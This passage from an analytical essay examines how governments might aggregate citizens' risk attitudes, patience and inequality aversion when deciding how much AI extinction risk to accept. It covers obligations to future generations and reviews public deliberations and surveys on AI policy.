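Unanimity protects that minority but would probably block every launch, since surveys have found that about a quarter of Americans at least somewhat agree that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Unanimity also favours whatever happens by default. If Bostrom is right that delay leads to deaths, a terminally ill person could ask why waiting, unlike launching, does not require her consent. A two-thirds or three-quarters majority is a compromise, though choosing between the two means deciding how much weight to give the cautious.

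The result also depends on whether analysts take the median before or after running a model. Nesje and colleagues put the philosophers' median ρ and median γ into a climate model and obtained a social cost of carbon of $219 per ton for 2020. When they ran the model separately for each philosopher and took the median of the resulting policy paths, the figure was $112. No philosopher in the survey held the combination of values behind the higher figure. An analyst who reports "the median view" should therefore say whether it is the median of people's values or of the policies those values support.

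### Keeping a range

A government may not need a single number. With γ between 1 and 3, all three groups would accept a danger of 5 percent and all would refuse 30 percent. Their differences matter only if the danger lies between about 8 and 28 percent. A minister who is given that range can tell when to pay for better surveys and when to pay for better estimates of the danger.

Researchers could also follow the expert surveys by asking people for the range of risks they could accept as well as their preferred limit. This may reveal a compromise that first choices alone would not show, as it did for the 2 percent discount rate. But people may state a wide range out of politeness or uncertainty, and it is much easier to be "comfortable" with a discount rate than with a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

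Whichever rule a government uses, it should combine beliefs and values separately. Independent errors in forecasts tend to cancel out, so an average of several estimates of the danger is often more accurate than a typical single estimate. This reason for averaging does not apply to values, because being unusually cautious is not an error.

Mixing attitudes to risk with estimates of danger can even produce a false consensus. Suppose one person has a risk aversion of γ = 1 and puts the danger at 20 percent, while another has γ = 3 and puts it at 5 percent. Both would vote to launch. If they then learned that the danger was 10 percent, the second person would withdraw her consent, because she had agreed only by underestimating the danger.

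### Counting people's views about equality

Attitudes to inequality are harder to combine because they concern other people's shares. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe propose asking participants how much they dislike having less than others and how much they dislike having more. A planner then subtracts these dislikes from each person's benefit and maximises the total.

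Suppose an AI's profits can give two people benefits of 10 and 2, or 5 each. A planner who adds up benefits chooses the unequal division, which totals 12. But if each unit of the gap between them reduces the richer person's benefit by 0.2 and the poorer person's by 0.4, the unequal division gives them 8.4 and −1.2, a total of 7.2. The planner then chooses the equal division, which totals 10.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, when aversion to inequality is mild, the loss in ordinary benefits rises at most in proportion to that aversion and doesn't depend on how many people take part. An individual can still lose heavily, and in the worst case their loss grows with the number of participants.

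A more basic objection is that some of these dislikes may not deserve to count. If the planner ignored the poorer person's resentment at being behind and kept only the richer person's discomfort at being ahead, the unequal division would score 10.4 and again rank first. Even after asking people about equality, someone still has to make an ethical decision about which of their feelings are reasons for policy.

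### Combining different degrees of patience

Differences in ρ cause a problem that differences in γ alone do not. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates it with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Constantine values a unit of well-being tomorrow at half a unit today, and Patience values it at 0.8. They choose whichever option gives the higher combined total.

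If the couple can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move one day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, they face the original choice and take the 10. The couple has changed its decision even though neither person's preferences have changed. Similarly, a society could plan to spend a year testing a dangerous AI before release, then release it as soon as it was ready.

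Jackson and Yariv prove that this difficulty also arises with methods other than adding up utilities. If people differ in patience, any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and ranks plans consistently over time must use one person's discount factor. When everyone's discount factor is different, that person is in effect a dictator.

A compromise discount factor fails because it can lead to choosing one plan when everybody prefers another. The table shows three plans for consumption over three days and their value to people who weight each day at 0, 0.5 or 1 times the day before.

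| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose society consists only of the people with weights of 0 and 1. Both prefer (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10), but a planner who used their average weight of 0.5 would choose (10, 10, 10).

If a third person really has a weight of 0.5, majority voting produces a cycle. Two of the three people prefer (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10). Two prefer (12, 4, 13) to (11, 4, 16). And two prefer (10, 10, 10) to (12, 4, 13). The person with the median weight does not decide the result, unlike the median voter in the vote on a single risk. A referendum on one launch with a stated danger can therefore produce a stable majority even if a vote among complete timetables for AI development cannot.

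The theorem assumes that each person discounts at a constant rate, that everyone evaluates the same stream of consumption, and that there are more than two periods. If everyone has the same ρ, society can average their utility functions and remain consistent, however much their values of γ differ.

Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory participants to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. They used tokens of three colours to stand for three dates, so nobody had to wait. About three quarters of the choosers favoured the present as Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

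*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) points to a further assumption, that society gives each person the same weight whenever it reconsiders the decision. Without that assumption, a society can be consistent and still take everyone's preferences into account, provided each person's weight shrinks over time at that person's own discount rate. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, but a day later his is 38 percent and hers is 62 percent. With those weights, they still prefer to wait for the 15 units, as they had planned.

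The drawback is that patient people gradually gain nearly all the weight. After ten days, Constantine's weight is less than 1 percent. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twins who split an inherited fortune equally. If the impatient twin spends her half quickly, she has no obvious claim to her sister's savings ten years later. This argument is convincing for two people who made their own choices. Millner and Heal accept that constant weights are more plausible when different groups decide at different times, as generations do. People living in 2060 will have had no part in an agreement made in 2026, and may see no reason to give the impatient people among them so little say.

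A government can also keep to its plan by making it hard to abandon, for example through a treaty or a law that only a large majority can repeal. This would help protect a planned safety pause, but would also make the pause harder to shorten if researchers found that the system was safe.

### One country or the whole world

These rules leave open who belongs to the society. For a tax or a hospital, the natural answer is the citizens who pay for it and use it. But extinction caused by AI would also kill people in countries that had no part in building it. One of the philosophers who responded to Nesje and colleagues wrote that harms to people abroad should have equal weight in judging a project, and there seems to be no reason to exempt a risk of death.

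The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If most Americans would accept a danger of up to 28 percent and most people elsewhere would accept only 8 percent, a national vote would approve a launch with a 20 percent danger and a worldwide vote would reject it. Counting countries instead of people could reverse the result again. If six small countries with a billion people in total would accept 28 percent and four large ones with seven billion would accept 8 percent, the limit would be 28 percent with one vote per country and 8 percent with one vote per person.

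Governments answer to their own citizens, and no worldwide electorate exists, so each country might decide separately. That would amount to the last rule in the table, under which any group may go ahead alone. If each of the three groups were a country able to build the AI, humanity would face whatever risk the boldest of them accepted. The same problem arises if countries are equally cautious but disagree about the danger. Suppose three governments all have γ = 2 and a limit of 13 percent, and they estimate the danger at 10, 15 and 20 percent. The first would launch, although the average estimate is above their shared limit. Without an agreement with the others, a country could not control the risk its citizens faced, even if it measured their attitudes perfectly.

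Researchers know too little about worldwide attitudes to say what such an agreement should contain. The study that recalculated the social cost of carbon with representative data from many countries shows that the choice of population can matter, but it was about climate change. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) uses a survey of about 80,000 laypeople, but the survey's public data include only combined indices of attitudes to time and to risk. These indices are not values of ρ or γ, so the paper also uses the expert survey by Drupp and colleagues, which has data on the parameters themselves. Even estimates based on surveys of the public may therefore depend on the answers of a few hundred economists, most of them in Europe and the Americas.

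The limits also depend on who receives the gains. People abroad who expected to gain little from the AI would have reason to accept less danger than people who expected to become much richer. A country that wanted the rest of the world's consent would therefore have to offer it a share of the benefits, and if the danger were above 14 percent, no share would be large enough for people with γ = 2.

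## Whether present people's answers can stand in for future people's interests

Even a vote of everyone alive would leave out people born later. Suppose a government plans to give an AI system control of its power grid and courts in a way that later governments could not easily undo. People living in 2100 would inherit the result. Before relying on a survey of today's citizens, the government has to answer three separate questions. How averse to risk and inequality will people in 2100 be? How much should their well-being count against that of people alive now? And what does the government owe to people whose existence depends on its choice?

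A survey can provide some evidence about future attitudes, because people in 2100 may resemble people today. But we could not determine how much future people's well-being should count from even a perfect forecast of their attitudes, because that is a moral question. For example, someone could know that her great-grandchildren will have γ = 2 and still wonder how much to give up for them.

### The case for relying on the living

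Only present people can authorise a decision, because people who are not yet born cannot vote, protest or remove a government. A government that overrules the living on behalf of the unborn is relying only on its own claim about what the unborn want. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) mostly criticises democracies for neglecting the future, but he counts it as a virtue that they do not readily make the sacrifice utopians and revolutionaries have demanded, that of a whole generation for a distant goal.

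Many people care about their children and grandchildren, so their survey answers reflect some concern for later generations. Thompson replies that this concern weakens for more distant generations, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead. Relying on it also makes the protection of future people depend on how much present people happen to care.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that even without concern for descendants, people's interest in their own survival already justifies far more protection than governments provide. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent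 chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list protective measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these measures together to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million Americans, that reduction would save about 181,500 lives on average. At 7 million dollars per statistical life, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is 1.27 trillion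 dollars. They assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits come after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to 646 billion dollars. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is 517 billion dollars, still more than the cost.

With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The weakest input is the reduction in risk, which is their judgement and not a measurement. But with these values for the other inputs, the benefit would match the cost if the measures reduced the risk by only 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Even at the lowest valuation, that spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about one chance in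 65,000.

Longtermists, who give high moral priority to humanity's distant future, might want governments to go much further. If it would be overwhelmingly bad for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice would be worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might pay scientists not to work on risky technologies, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. Shulman and Thornley expect that voters would soon remove such a government.

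They also argue that the extra sacrifice would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point. If the government then halves the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation, it removes only another quarter of a point.

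Refuges are an exception. A bunker from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation fails the ordinary test because it would do almost nothing for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund it from what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold a moral commitment even if they gained nothing themselves. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

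The 5 dollars is an illustration, not a survey result. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists can raise the true figure by persuasion. They cite Schubert and colleagues, who found that many more people regard extinction as uniquely bad when reminded of the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that citizens who feared being overruled might exclude longtermists from politics altogether, which would be worse for both present and future people.

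The argument is convincing when safety costs money but weaker when it requires delay, because the interests of the living and the unborn then diverge. A ten-year pause in AI development could deny an 80-year-old her only chance of a new treatment, but would affect someone born in 2150 very little. Shulman and Thornley themselves mention that very cautious regulation could deprive present people of cures, and Bostrom's model often favours an early launch partly because it counts only existing people. Present people could therefore have good reason to support a large safety budget but oppose a long pause.

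### People who cannot vote or complain

Thompson calls democracy's bias against later generations "presentism" and traces it to four causes. People prefer immediate benefits to distant ones. Democracies treat the people affected by a law as its best judges, which in practice means people alive now. Politicians want results before their terms end. And older voters are numerous, so spending tends to favour them over children.

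Surveys are not tied to the electoral timetable, but they still reflect respondents' preference for immediate benefits. Respondents who discount the future will also do so on behalf of future people who would object. Thompson cites research by Cropper, Aydede and Portney in which people valued saving lives in the future less than saving lives today, although later studies attributed part of the difference to the wording of the questions.

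Reserving seats in parliament for representatives of the future would not make anyone accountable to future people, because the representatives will have left office before some of those people are born. They would also have to guess what future people want. Thompson concedes that nobody can be sure whether distant generations will want national parks, but thinks we can safely assume they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease.

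Thompson's solution is for the living to act as trustees of the democratic process. At a minimum, they should leave later citizens as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have themselves. A more demanding version asks them to increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing their own. He suggests an independent body that could temporarily halt a law and ask the courts to review it. It could also require governments to publish "posterity impact statements" that justify any harm to future citizens' power to govern themselves.

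Under this principle, the government with the power grid would need to know whether people in 2100 could take back control, not whether they will have γ = 1 or γ = 3. This is an advantage because engineers and lawyers can investigate reversibility today. But the principle does not determine how much present people should give up to keep a decision reversible. It clearly counts against extinction, which would end collective decisions for good, but it does not determine whether a 1 percent risk of extinction is acceptable.

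### The most cautious reasonable attitude

Some decisions expose future people to risk whichever option a government chooses, so it has to assume some attitude to risk on their behalf. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes that people choosing for someone else should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have.

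Buchak's measure of caution differs from γ. In her theory, a person may be cautious because she gives extra weight to worse outcomes, even if every additional dollar is worth the same to her. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + r(p) · (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the chance of the better outcome. A person who simply maximises expected utility has r(p) = p, and a cautious person has a lower r(p). With r(p) = p², a coin toss between nothing and 100 dollars is worth 25 dollars, because r(0.5) is 0.25. An economist who assumed the standard formula would conclude that this person had γ = 0.5, although her utility does not curve at all. Surveys based on gambles can therefore mistake one kind of caution for the other.

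Buchak tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable attitude is to care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, which is far more cautious than most people are. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to that limit. She applies it to a simplified choice between unrestricted industry, with a 5 percent chance of drastic climate change, and strict limits on emissions, which reduce the chance to 1 percent. For future people, drastic change has a utility of −10,000. If it doesn't happen, their utility is 500 without the limits and 0 with them. Present people have the same utilities, except that drastic change has a utility of −1,000 for them. The table shows the value of each policy.

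| Whose prospects, and which attitude | Unrestricted industry | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, r(p) = p | −25 | −100 |
| Future people, r(p) = p^2.5 | −764 | −248 |
| Present people, r(p) = p | 425 | −10 |

If future people are indifferent to risk, present and future people both prefer unrestricted industry. If future people are as cautious as Buchak assumes by default, each of them gains 516 from strict limits, while each present person loses 435. If the two groups are the same size, the limits are then the better policy only if a future person's interests get at least 84 percent of the weight of a present person's. Buchak assumes that the weights are equal or nearly equal. A government that accepted her rule about risk but gave future people half weight would choose unrestricted industry instead, so forecasting future people's attitudes to risk is not enough to decide the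 policy.

Buchak argues against using the average attitude in a survey. She thinks a small group may speak for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it or if the small group is a representative sample, but the living meet neither condition with respect to the unborn. She also thinks that whoever imposes a risk must justify it. For example, a driver who discovers that the seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she repaired the belts.

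The comparison is harder to apply when it's unclear which choice is more cautious. If a country rejected an AI that would have prevented a pandemic in 2090, the pandemic's victims could complain too. Buchak's rule can account for this. It gives extra weight to bad outcomes under every option, so it doesn't automatically favour the slower one.

The rule would make a large difference to a gamble on AI. Suppose a future generation that will certainly exist must either keep its present consumption or accept a gamble that leads to either tenfold consumption or death. Suppose also that the value of life comes from Jones's calibration.

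| γ | Highest acceptable risk of death, r(p) = p | Highest acceptable risk of death, r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 12% |
| 2 | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% |

For each value of γ, Buchak's default more than halves the acceptable risk. A government that measured γ precisely among people alive today would still have to decide whether to add this extra caution on behalf of future people, whom it cannot ask.

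### Giving each generation's preferences a weight

Economists have weighed future interests using pure time preference, ρ. In *The Social Discount Rate* (2004), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argue that a government should generally be more patient than its citizens. They start with a single person's life. Suppose a woman gives tomorrow's well-being half the weight of today's. Economists usually judge what is good for her by her preferences today. But she will have preferences tomorrow too, and she is unlikely to think then that yesterday mattered twice as much as the day she is living through.

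Consider a person who today gives tomorrow half as much weight as today, and a planner who adds her present preferences to those she will hold tomorrow. If tomorrow she gives no weight to the day before, today counts for 1 in total and tomorrow for 1.5 (0.5 from her present preferences and 1 from her later ones). If she gives the day before half weight, both days count for 1.5. The totals match her present ratio of two to one only if she gives the day before double weight. A planner who considers only her present preferences therefore favours the present merely because she was asked today.

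In Jackson and Yariv's theorem, a society that is consistent over time and respects its members' unanimous preferences must adopt one member's level of patience. Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke relax the unanimity condition in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018). Their social planner has to follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, so the planner can override a preference shared by everyone alive today if later generations would disagree. The planner can then be consistent over time and give everyone some influence. If the time horizon is long enough, this generally requires the planner to be more patient than the most patient individual.

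Suppose each generation gives the next one's well-being a weight of 0.5 relative to its own, and a planner gives it 0.9. Of the planner's weight, 0.5 reflects the present generation's concern for its successors and 0.4 comes from the successors' own preferences. A planner who used 0.5 would ignore the successors' own preferences.

These results imply that if the most patient respondents to a survey have a ρ of 0.5 percent, society's rate should be below that, and an average of everyone's answers would be too high. The theory does not determine whether the rate should be 0.4 percent or zero, so a government still needs an ethical argument about how much the unborn should count. It also does not determine γ. Both papers assume that there will be later dates and later people, which an extinction risk puts in doubt.

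### Richer and poorer descendants

Even if generations count equally, at γ = 2 a dollar for someone ten times richer than people today counts one hundredth as much as a dollar now, and a dollar for someone ten times poorer counts a hundred times as much. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich in 23 years, so inequality aversion would be a reason to help the poor of 2026 rather than save for their descendants. But if an AI disaster left survivors with a tenth of today's income, the same γ would be a reason to put the survivors first.

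Even a small chance of poverty can reverse the comparison. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that people in 2100 will be ten times richer than people today and a 1 percent chance that they will be ten times poorer. The last column of the table shows the average value of a dollar that reaches them whichever happens, relative to a dollar now.

| γ | If they are ten times richer | If they are ten times poorer | Average value |
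|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |

At γ = 2, the 1 percent chance of poverty almost exactly offsets the 99 percent chance of wealth. At γ = 1, a dollar does more good spent now than saved, and at γ = 3 it does ten times more good if saved. These comparisons assume the money survives the disaster. Shares in AI companies might be worthless when people needed them, whereas stores of food or seed would keep their value.

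Inequality within a future generation matters too. If average income rises tenfold because half the population becomes 19 times as rich and the other half gains nothing, a dollar shared equally between the halves counts about half as much as a dollar now, rather than the one hundredth it would count if everyone became ten times as rich. Present people who expect their descendants to be rich should therefore consider whether they are thinking of all their descendants or only some.

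Even if later generations are richer, Thompson thinks they need not accept better technology as compensation for massive, irreversible damage. A γ for income cannot measure such a loss. People in 2100 might be ten times richer and still have a strong complaint if an earlier generation had permanently given away their power to govern themselves.

### People who exist only if humanity survives

Major policies also change who will be born, because they affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Thompson explains that this creates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a reckless energy policy leaves the people of 2200 with depleted resources but lives worth living. Those particular people would never have existed under a more careful policy, so the reckless one did not make them worse off. Anyone who objects to the reckless policy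 needs a reason that does not depend on harm to specific individuals, such as the value of human flourishing.

Extinction also changes how many people will exist. Longtermists commonly hold that a long future would probably contain far more happiness than misery, so preventing extinction has enormous expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that risk aversion can reverse this conclusion. He compares four futures, measured in years of extremely happy life.

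| Future | Chance without any action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people live extremely happily for a billion years | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| A middling future | Almost 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| Ten billion people suffer intensely for a billion years | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

A donation to an imaginary Happy Future Fund would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raise the chances of the other three futures in proportion. Its expected benefit is equivalent to about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

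The result changes under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^1.5, which is much less cautious than her default. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, and the middling future is not good enough to make up the difference. Donating to the fund becomes worse than doing nothing, and a charity that brought about a painless end to humanity would be better than either. With Pettigrew's numbers, this happens at any exponent above about 1.4.

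Pettigrew does not himself recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermists' theory of value, or their view that only outcomes matter, must be wrong, but he takes no position on that conclusion.

The reversal also depends heavily on his inputs. If the miserable future were a hundred times less likely, the fund would be worthwhile even at an exponent of 2.5. And if the fund could keep the chance of the miserable future from rising, it would be better than doing nothing at every level of caution, because it would only replace extinction with better futures. To do this, it would have to reduce the chance of misery given survival by about one part in 100,000. The argument therefore supports working on the quality of the future more than it supports welcoming humanity's end.

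Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, makes a more basic objection. Pettigrew suggests combining the risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for cautious people, and applying the result to humanity's total well-being. Mogensen shows that this can override the people whose attitudes it is meant to respect. Suppose two people are each sure of a well-being of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so a planner concerned with the total sees no risk and tosses it. But if each person has r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would rather keep their 5.

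Respecting people's attitudes would mean evaluating a gamble from each person's point of view and then adding up the results. This works only for people who exist whatever happens. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no level of well-being in the outcome where she never exists, so her prospects cannot be calculated. Treating her well-being in that outcome as zero would solve the problem, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a nonexistent person could have a level of well-being.

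He also tests a rule that evaluates each person's prospects on the assumption that the population she belongs to will exist. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one possible outcome, without affecting anyone else, lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.55. Hardly anyone who wanted to respect people's attitudes to risk would accept this result.

Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes may be largely irrelevant to the long-run future. His objection also affects Buchak's climate argument, because climate policy influences who is born. Great caution about the distant future may still be right, but it needs a justification other than the presumed wishes of the people who will live then.

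If people who don't exist can't have wishes about being created, the wishes of the living matter more. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may also favour survival for a time, but will probably favour extinction eventually. If AI is as dangerous as some people fear, the present generation could be among the last. On Handfield's view, a survey of how much people alive today want humanity to continue would then measure one of the main reasons for preserving it.

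## Deliberation and asking people to speak for future generations

Most people who answer a survey question about whether humanity should continue have probably never thought about it. A deliberative process gives participants information, lets them hear other people's reasons, and leaves them time to change their minds. Suppose a woman would refuse an AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If an engineer convinces her that the chance is only 3 percent, she may support the project although her attitude to risk, γ, has not changed. If a neighbour describes living with an incurable disease, she may decide that the benefits matter more than she thought. If she has a few days to reflect, she may notice that two of her answers conflict. Researchers studying attitudes to risk therefore have to record beliefs about the danger separately, before and after the discussion.

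In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Organisers compare their opinions before and after. A control group answers the same questions without taking part, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. With groups this size, the difference in support between participants and controls after the event would have to be about 9 percentage points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after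 makes smaller differences detectable.

Discussion changes some opinions about AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported some substantial shifts after an earlier forum on chatbots for the technology company Meta. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10, but people can enjoy a discussion without it improving their judgment.

### One evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched the survey answers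 that 89 people gave before and after the event.

Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because respondents chose between seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

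| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or because they deferred to the speaker. Two experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to show a trend. People rated their familiarity only after the event, which may have influenced how much they thought they had known beforehand.

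The participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate at the start was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023, although the researchers' question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. The main speaker was also one of the study's two researchers, and some participants may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it, although they answered anonymously.

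Even a lasting change would not show how averse the audience was to risk. In Jones's calibration, someone with γ = 1 would accept at most a 28 percent risk for a tenfold rise in consumption. The average estimate of the risk was above that limit both before and after the event, so such a person who shared it would have refused the gamble both times.

### What public deliberations on AI have asked

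In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe. The sample matched the country by age, sex, income and region. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and reply. According to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. They could also add their own, and they wrote 44 of the final 136 statements, including the five most popular.

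The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and avoid relying too much on something they don't understand. The lowest-ranked was a call to remove regulations and let AI "run wild". On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above statements about any particular kind of harm.

This exercise was closer to a survey than a discussion, because only six of the 1,000 participants joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as the view that humanity should not touch AI at all. About a quarter of Americans believe something close to this. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation and described work it was already doing, but did not name any decision it had changed.

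The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, in which people in many countries answer questions every other month through an online system that uses AI to guide the discussion and translate. The questions cover how people use AI, how far they trust it and how they expect it to affect their lives. The organisation's accounts of 2025 differ. *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, while *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. The first also reports that 58 percent of people agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The second puts that figure at 37 percent and gives 58 percent as the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives. The two questions were probably confused in the first account, and an official who relied on it would wrongly believe that a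 majority wanted AI to take decisions for them.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies recruit far fewer people and give them more time. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of the Swiss technical university EPFL, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the assembly, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. Fewer than 3 percent of the people invited volunteered, and they differed somewhat from the rest. People on the political right made up 11 percent of those who answered the questionnaire, 7 percent of the volunteers and 8 percent of the members.

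Over four days, the members heard from experts and two national politicians, chose five issues and drafted 20 proposals. They called for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The tax comes closest to expressing inequality aversion, but the members did not set a rate or say how much lost output they would accept. None of the proposals deals with catastrophic risk, although 63 percent of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In an exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, while the Harvard audience had become more worried. Deliberation can therefore shift attitudes to AI in either direction, and the choice of speakers and topics probably matters a great deal.

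AI companies have also asked people about products. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if, for instance, the user had to approve the final step. Many thus set conditions on the use of AI, which a yes-or-no question would have missed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but does not mention any product that the company changed because of them.

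| Process | Participants | Task | Response from decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities, 2023 | 1,000 Americans, six of them in a discussion | Rank statements about safe AI | OpenAI replied but named no changed decision |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Thousands of people in about 70 countries | Answer questions on the use of AI and trust in it | The organisers say that companies and governments used the results |
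| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | Discuss limits and safeguards for agents | Companies welcomed the findings |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | Choose issues and draft proposals | None reported; the organisers plan to publicise the results |

Larger political bodies have given similar replies. About 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI among the topics. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. That promise is hard to test unless officials publish their plans before the panel meets and explain afterwards what they changed.

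An open consultation can reach many more people but cannot give them much to consider. In *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, a French online consultation that ended in October 2025, 33,922 people took part and cast 102,236 votes on 1,025 proposals, an average of about three votes each. The people most interested in AI were the most likely to join.

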